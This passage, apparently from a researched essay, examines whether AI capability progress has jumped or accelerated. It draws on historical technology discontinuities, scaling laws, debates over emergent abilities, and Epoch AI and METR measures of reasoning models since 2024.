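| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

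The *Great Eastern* is the least certain entry. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the estimate that it was 400 years ahead of the trend assumes that ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the growth of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. An accelerating trend can therefore account for most of an apparent jump, but nobody can be sure in advance that the acceleration will continue.

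On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a robust jump of over a century. Such jumps were large enough to supply about 14% of all progress in the average trend. The 0.1% figure is the starting point for estimating whether a measure will jump next year. But the dispute about AGI is over whether AI will reach a particular level through a jump, so 14% is the better starting point there. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This slightly weakens AI Impacts' earlier argument against expecting a jump near AGI, which relied on jumps being rare.

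Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped AI Impacts with its data, tried to avoid the bias towards technologies that jump. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps large and assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. He therefore estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump. For those that do, he put the chance at about 1% per year, or 0.1% per year across all technologies.

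The match with AI Impacts' figure is weaker support than it looks, because Sempere worked mostly from encyclopedia articles and counted wartime radar as a jump even though it had improved through several versions. One critic said that some of his categories, such as robotics, contain many separate technologies, so the chance for any single one should be lower. For AI, Sempere guessed a 30% chance of a large, robust jump, at perhaps 2% a year, and said more thought might change the estimate substantially.

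### Changes of rate and neglected measures

A jump often comes with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace warned that she had counted these cases quickly and that someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

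If AI jumps ahead by one year and then returns to its old speed, every later advance arrives one year early, whereas if its speed doubles, an advance that was ten years away arrives in five. Progress can also speed up without a clear jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and then by 164 miles an hour each year. But the new records came so close together that no single one was ten years ahead of the long-run average.

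*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test that can separate a jump in level from a change in rate. The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curves best predicted later results. One option was a pair of straight lines, one for older language models and one for reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to write out long working before they answer. If the second line starts higher, the level has jumped, and if it is steeper, the rate has changed. The paper found both on three of the four measures.

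Jumps were also much more common in measures that did not track a technology's main purpose. AI Impacts looked at 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship, and found an average of 4.6 jumps in each. Six other measures were closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. These averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large.

The history of Atlantic crossings also suggests that neglected measures jump more. While shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, the record improved in small steps. Fewer people seem to have cared about the record in the age of aircraft, and it improved in bigger steps. In 1979 the crew of a 1965 airliner set a subsonic record, apparently without much planning, which suggests that somebody could have set it years earlier. AI Impacts considered this only weak evidence, and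 Grace still listed the question as open in 2020.

The capability claim covers measures that people work on, so a jump on a neglected measure counts only a little against it. This exception helps the gradualists, but it also allows for the decisive change that Yudkowsky expected on tasks few people were tracking.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts examined two measures of AI itself and found no ten-year jump in either. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. (This seems to be the same jump that AI Impacts' page on AGI dates to 2007 and puts slightly higher.) Faster computers may explain part of the jump, because the Swedish testers moved some programs to them at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists,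 whose computers had not changed, also showed a large jump, so the new program and the faster computers probably both contributed.

The other case was AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other team in the competition's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a jump of only three years using the error rate itself, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal, though many people remember AlexNet's win as the moment deep learning took off. None of these numbers is very reliable, because the competition had only two earlier years of results, too few to show what curve progress had been following.

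### The size of a jump today

Ten years of progress is a much larger jump in a field that moves as fast as AI than in a slower one. Time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, has doubled roughly every seven months over the long run. At that rate, ten years contain about 17 doublings, so a ten-year jump would put a new model at roughly 140,000 times its expected level. A one-year jump would put it at 3.3 times that level.

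| Size of jump | If the measure doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 times the expected level | 8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |
| Ten years | About 140,000 times | About 1 billion times |

These figures compare the new model with the level the trend predicted for its release date, not with the previous record. Suppose the trend predicted tasks that take a person one hour. A model one year ahead of the trend could do tasks that take a person a little over three hours, one two years ahead could do tasks that take about eleven hours, and one ten years ahead could do tasks that take about 70 years of full-time work. A single release could therefore transform the world and still fall short of AI Impacts' threshold.

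A participant in a discussion of Sempere's estimate gave another example of how strict the bar is. In 2020 the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The participant imagined that a secret trillion-dollar project came to light, raising spending on the largest project 10,000-fold. The computing power behind the largest AI systems had been growing so quickly that even this would have been a jump of slightly less than four years.

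There are still good reasons to keep the ten-year bar. AI Impacts chose it in advance, and lowering it after seeing the results would be unfair to the people who made the predictions. The bar is also in years, and a government that needs five years to prepare loses the same amount of time to a five-year jump whether the technology usually improves quickly or slowly.

A sensible compromise is to keep ten years as the test of the original claim and add smaller thresholds at one and two years. A one-year jump could use up most of the time a company or regulator had set aside to prepare. A two-year jump on a measure that people had worked on would be modest evidence against the capability claim, and jumps closer to ten years would be stronger evidence.

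Measurement errors matter more with the smaller bars. If a trend doubles every seven months, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two is off by seven months, which is more than half of a one-year jump. AI Impacts' base rates also don't apply, because nobody has counted how often technologies make one-year jumps. The chess jump of 2008 and AlexNet would both pass the two-year bar, so jumps of that size had already happened in AI before the gradualists made their predictions.

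### How measurements go wrong

People can easily find a jump if they choose the measure after the advance. AI Impacts refused to count contrived measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, but more reasonable measures can cause the same problem. Jumps equal to over a century of progress at the earlier rate have about a 0.1% chance of occurring per trend per year. Someone who follows 100 independent measures for ten years should therefore expect to find about one, and can then present that measure as the only one that mattered. People can also search until they find a smooth curve, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about business as usual. In both cases, the warning sign is that nobody had plotted the measure before the advance.

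A measure may also miss the kind of progress taking place. Developers often use training loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training loss does not capture gains from the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability.

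A trend is too short to measure a jump against if the size of the jump depends on the scale of the graph, as it did with AlexNet. Epoch AI also had a short trend for one of its four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It found no acceleration on them, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real one.

Tests also have ceilings, so once most models score close to 100%, even a huge improvement can add only a few points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had reached its ceiling. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.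 A curve that flattens near the top of a test is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed, and an "at least" estimate sets no upper limit on the size of a jump.

Changes in how people run a test, such as the faster computers on the Swedish chess list, can create a jump or conceal one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes many choices at every stage of testing that can affect a model's score, which makes any two results hard to compare. The best check is to run the old and new systems again under the same conditions.

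Indices that combine many tests avoid some of these problems but can smooth out jumps. If one ability in twenty improves sharply, the average may hardly move, so the separate tests need checking as well. An index's units also depend partly on its statistical model, which determines how a rise from 50% to 60% on one test compares with a rise from 80% to 90% on another. Two indices may rise together only because they include the same kinds of task. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration relied mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and the researchers warned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much.

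Researchers' incentives can also make progress look smoother. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gave the example of batch normalisation, the training technique that Christiano had mentioned. Removing it from later image-recognition systems would make them much worse. But the system in the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%, probably because the researchers stopped tuning it once they had beaten the record. Greenblatt concluded that smooth progress on benchmarks might not predict smooth progress in a future where people had stronger incentives to develop a new idea fully. One way to detect the problem is to remove an idea from later systems and check whether their performance falls by much more than the idea seemed to add at first.

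Release dates don't show how quickly laboratories are advancing. If a company made a two-year leap in private and released it in eight instalments, the public record would look smooth. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because they add more record-setting points to the graph. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its analysis with daily values filled in between releases, and its main conclusions held. But this check can't show what a company had developed before releasing it.

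Outsiders have few ways to check whether AI progress has jumped. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what is happening inside AI companies, and proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence. They could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

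## Scaling curves and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models are a good test of the capability claim because researchers have tracked their progress closely since before GPT-3. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. A scaling law is an equation for how the loss falls as developers use more computation, text or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

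### The equations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made scaling laws well known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when they made the best use of an amount of computation *C*, the loss *L* followed

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant. The equations for parameters and data have the same form, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. Because the exponents are so small, progress is steady but expensive. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much computation lowers it by about 11%, and halving it takes roughly a million times as much.

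The researchers knew the curve had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the curve to a hundred times as much computation and found at most a slight departure. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher departed noticeably from the trend on many kinds of text, either because DeepMind had trained it too little or because the trend itself had begun to bend.

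Too little training was at least part of the problem. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a new equation:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and the other two terms are the loss added by the limited size of the network and the limited amount of text. Under the 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times as much computation would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Under the new equation, the developer would increase both to about 3.2 times their original size.

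To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. Ngo had doubted that AI developers would find every simple but powerful improvement, and the leading laboratories had missed this one for about two years, though correcting the mistake brought a solid gain rather than a leap.

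Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss by fitting the scaling law *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c* to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here *C* is the training computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the forecast was very accurate for the final loss on the company's own code.

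OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results OpenAI plotted and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI made these forecasts before it knew the results, which makes them good evidence, but it also chose which ones to publish.

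### Whether the curves still hold

Recent research mostly confirms the curves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that nearly all studies that fitted the simple 2020 equation found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted the exponent for data from two properties of text: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text, which suggests that the curve comes partly from language itself.

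Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced most of this unreliability to poorly chosen training settings. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a reliable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was clear, and with 256 it was accurate, even for models with four million parameters. They still warned against extrapolating too far, because small errors compound.

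The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that more computation in the first stage of training still improved results for the largest models. But a growing share of progress came from later training and from computation used while the model is answering, which the original curves don't cover. The curves have therefore held up well, but they describe a smaller part of AI progress than they did in 2020.

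### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Christiano's argument was about usefulness, and a small fall in loss could make a model much more useful, so a smooth loss curve does not establish the capability claim. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, comparing the loss to an economy's total output, which can grow smoothly without showing which new technologies caused the growth.

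*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent examples. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

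In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. For example, a typical test of adding two long numbers gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* digits right with probability *p*^*n*, so a steady rise in *p* can look like a sudden rise in ability.

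The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that one mistake ruins the result:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 68 steps |

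The score rises modestly, from 8 to 9.9, when a grader gives credit for each step, but the success rate rises from 11% to 90% when the grader checks only the final result. The table is only a simple illustration, because real steps are not independent and a model can correct mistakes it detects.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that the smaller models sometimes got the whole answer right, but so rarely that a test with few questions wouldn't show it. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

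Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores were stuck near chance. But they did not think all-or-nothing scoring could explain everything, and later experiments support that view. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, results improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The researchers rescored two of these four tests by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and found the same bend, which is a change in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump.

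Another objection to calling emergence a mirage is practical. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. A company that wants a working program gets little from one with nine correct parts and a fault in the tenth. If the success rate on the whole program rises from 11% to 60%, the company may start using the model, even though the model's accuracy on each part has risen only from 80% to 95%. The jump is then a threshold effect that is real for the user but has a gradual cause. This supports both Yudkowsky's point that a slightly worse system can be much less useful and Christiano's point that the slightly worse system will exist first.

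### Forecasting a sudden ability

A threshold effect does less harm if people can predict it. Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models would begin to beat chance on four standard tests, using only models that could not yet do so. When they gave these weaker models extra training on a task, the ability appeared earlier, and more examples made it appear earlier still. They traced this pattern back to models with almost no extra training to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. However, it requires someone to choose the task in advance and collect examples of it, which is hard for a danger that nobody has thought of.

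Average performance across many tests is easier to forecast than single abilities. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives an equation that predicts this average from the loss, but leaves predicting individual tests to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 of those individual tests and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included some that improved suddenly and others that were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with scale, so the share of sudden improvements was below 61%. Results also varied with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved smoothly while another's rose and fell, and the two groups had offered different numbers of possible answers.

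Better methods can recover some of the lost predictability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the past results of publicly available models and used it to predict their accuracy on 66 tests. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work on choosing between training datasets, in which scores based on probabilities made results on five well-known tests over 80% predictable from models with 0.01% of the final computation. But choosing the better of two datasets is easier than predicting when a model will first be able to do something new.

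### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The results on emergence compare models of different sizes, but the capability claim is about progress over time. OpenAI published eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same day, so the sharp rise in arithmetic ability between the smaller and larger versions doesn't show a sudden jump over time. Showing one would require a comparison with earlier releases.

How far a release moves along a scaling curve depends largely on how much more computation its developer used than for the previous release. A company that increases computation a hundredfold between releases may skip the stage at which a model is right a third of the time, which users might have seen if the company had also released a model after the first tenfold increase.

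*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for estimating the size of such steps. It combines 38 tests into one scale of ability, on which the best models gained about 0.35 points a year before April 2024. Within three families of models built with the same methods, ability rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 points, or a little over a year of progress at that rate. A hundredfold increase would add about two years' worth. By a rough estimate, a ten-year jump from computation alone would take a billion times as much, though a few tens of millions of times might be enough. The paper also estimates that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year, with a very wide margin of error.

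OpenAI published GPT-3 about 15 months after GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. The 2020 scaling equation would predict a loss about 30% lower than GPT-2's if data were not a limit. GPT-3's loss followed the earlier curve, so there was no jump relative to the computation used. Measuring the advance in years of progress is harder, because few broad tests had enough earlier results to show a trend before GPT-3. MMLU, for example, came out a few months after it.

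Yudkowsky had suggested that many abilities "clicked" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Results from the smaller versions of GPT-3, which help fill that gap, are mostly evidence against this. Three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit addition appeared only at 175 billion. No version of GPT-3 did reliably better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's creators suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much computation. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's suggestion comes from an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which all four tests where improvement started late began to improve at about the same loss. But the four tests were two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and one set of mathematics problems given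 in both languages, so they may reflect only two kinds of ability.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is easier to score. It got 86.4% on MMLU, a test on which several laboratories had been competing. Gopher had scored about 60% in December 2021. By October 2022 the record was 75.2% for models with extra training suited to the test and 70.7% for language models without it. The table shows how far GPT-4 was above the score expected if progress from Gopher to each of these records had continued at the same rate. The logistic curve allows for scores rising more slowly as they approach 100%.

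| Earlier record | Lead over a straight line | Lead over a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2%, with extra training | 3 months | 6 months |
| 70.7%, without extra training | 11 months | 16 months |

Each trend rests on only two points. Starting from Chinchilla instead of Gopher can raise the lead to about three years, but that estimate relies on a gain of three percentage points over seven months. GPT-4 also seems somewhat early on the combined scale. It scored 1.60, and Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models released a year later, scored only 1.67. If Claude 3 Opus was on trend, GPT-4 was about ten months ahead. After GPT-4, the rate of progress did not rise in a lasting way until 2024.

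GPT-4's result on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, looks more dramatic, but it is another threshold effect. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, up from 213 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Most human candidates score between those numbers, so a moderate improvement moved the model from near the bottom 10% of candidates to near the top 10%. AI developers had not been using the exam to track progress. On other exams, such as the writing part of a graduate school admissions test, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

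OpenAI also measured usefulness more directly by showing people both models' answers to about 5,200 requests. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, which is a clear improvement, but the older model could evidently still do much of the same work.

### Verdict on the capability claim, 2020 to 2023

The record from 2020 to 2023 moderately supports the capability claim. GPT-4's lead on MMLU was probably between three and 16 months, far below the ten-year threshold, and even the least reliable estimate was about three years. Developers had worked hard on that test, so a large jump would have counted heavily against Christiano. GPT-3 adds less support. Its loss followed the trend, but nobody had good earlier measures of usefulness to compare it with.

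The same years barely test Yudkowsky's view, because he expected the decisive change to come from something other than language models like these. They also show a problem with relying on gradual progress for warning. A developer could predict GPT-4's loss from models that used a ten-thousandth of the computation, but the best method for predicting a new ability worked only up to a fourfold increase in computation.

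## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI announced o3 later that month but did not release it until April 2025. Training models to reason changed the method more than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did, so it is a harder test of the capability claim.

### How reasoning models learn

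Researchers had most of the techniques behind reasoning models years earlier. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and other OpenAI researchers had a language model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, then trained a second model to pick the best one. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and other Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead a model to write out its own steps. Eight examples raised the score of Google's PaLM on the same kind of problem from 18% to 57%, with no further training. That year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The improved model then wrote better solutions for the next round of training.

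OpenAI never published its full recipe for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its working each time. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then receives a score

*A* = (*r* − *mean*) / *standard deviation*

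where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes, with answers that a computer can check.

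DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without first showing it any human-approved worked solutions. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer answers and go back over its earlier steps. Its score on the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately must fit the whole solution into very little computation. Writing out the steps gives it more computation, somewhere to keep intermediate results, and a chance to catch mistakes. On a ten-step task, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step could raise its success rate from about 60% to about 90% by learning to correct four out of five of its errors. OpenAI found that o1's AIME score rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and while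 answering, so each doubling of computation added a similar number of points.

### Large gains on some tests and small gains on others

On the AIME, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The score rose to 83% when o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer. Part of the jump from 12% to 74% is a threshold effect. If a typical problem took ten independent steps, those scores would correspond to getting each step right 81% and 97% of the time. The error rate per step would still have fallen about sixfold.

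The announcement of o3 brought another set of large gains. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python software, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7%. FrontierMath was less than two months old, so there was no earlier trend to compare its gain with.

Scores on other tests hardly changed. RE-Bench gives AI systems open-ended problems in machine-learning research, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for a reference solution by human experts. The highest score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Progress on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, did not accelerate.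 Epoch AI suggested that this might be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for.

The gains were largest on tasks where a program could check the answer, as expected from the training method. Measures that combine many tasks are therefore more useful for scoring the predictions.

### How the combined measures work

METR's time horizon starts with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the form

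*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time, averaged across tasks that take a person two hours. The system itself usually finishes several times faster. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original scale, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would.

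Epoch AI's capability index starts with test scores. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted the equation

*score* = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, but models in between have taken some of each, which lets the researchers place all of them on one scale. The equation contains no dates, so nothing in it forces progress to look smooth.

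Epoch AI's public version of the index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point on the original scale equals about 24 points on the public one. The index also correlates closely with METR's time horizons. In a comparison by Ho and colleagues, ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons.

### The rates before and after 2024

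Both measures rose faster after 2024 than before.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original index, best models | 0.35 points a year until April 2024 | 0.69 points a year |
| Public index, best models | About 8 points a year until April 2024 | About 15 points a year |
| Public index, by type of model | 6 points a year without reasoning | 14 points a year with reasoning |
| Time horizon | Doubling every 196 days, averaged over 2019 to 2025 | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 |

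Over the whole period they studied, Ho and colleagues found an average gain of 0.55 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every record-setting model in their data after that date was a reasoning model.

The figures for time horizons are less certain. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time was 89 days, but METR gave no interval for that estimate. The shorter doubling times are partly due to a new set of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

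Any single test for a break is open to doubt. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time. In the real data, the later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of their threshold of two. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. But several curves that speed up continuously did nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a break on any particular date.

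The dates also don't quite fit the view that reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October. The method may explain some of the five-month gap, because a trend line that can change slope but not jump tends to bend early if the data contain a sudden step.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, provides a better check. If scores had kept rising from GPT-4o's at the old rate of 0.35 points a year, it would have scored 2.05. Ho and colleagues put it at 2.09, almost exactly on the old trend, even though its training run was probably the largest up to that time. OpenAI's o1 had scored 2.28 two months earlier. This suggests that reasoning training, or something introduced with it, caused most of the difference.

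### How far ahead the first reasoning models were

Before the break, scores on the original index rose by 0.352 points a year. GPT-4o scored 1.77 in May 2024. At that rate, the score would have reached about 1.89 (1.77 + 0.352 × 122/365) by 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1-preview. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16, which is 0.27 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate (0.27/0.352 = 0.77 years).

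The table repeats the calculation for later models, using the scores of Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Release | Expected score | Actual score | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 9 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 10 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.10 | 2.51 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.20 | 2.65 | 15 months |

Other reasonable trends give different answers. On the public index, a trend that starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rises at the earlier rate of 8 points a year puts o1-mini seven months ahead and o1 13 months ahead. At the slower rate for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the leads grow to about 11 and 19 months. Epoch AI gives o1-mini's score a 90% interval of 133 to 138, and that uncertainty alone allows a lead of two to nine months at the 8-point rate. The largest estimate, about 28 months for o1-mini,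 comes from drawing the old trend through only GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 was probably well ahead of its own trend, so that line is too flat.

The initial jump was therefore probably between seven and 19 months, around the one-year bar and far below the ten-year one. AI developers had been working hard on mathematics and programming for years, so the small size of the jump is evidence for the capability claim. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Ho and colleagues built their index in 2025, after the advance, though many of its tests were older.

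AI's lead over the old trend kept growing after the jump in 2024, whereas a jump with no change in rate would have left the lead constant. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 on the public index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Growth of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have produced a score of about 149, so AI was roughly three years ahead of the old trend. Only about seven months of that lead had appeared with o1-mini, so the faster rate has mattered much more than the initial jump.

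The long comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which estimates uncertainty better.

### The newest readings

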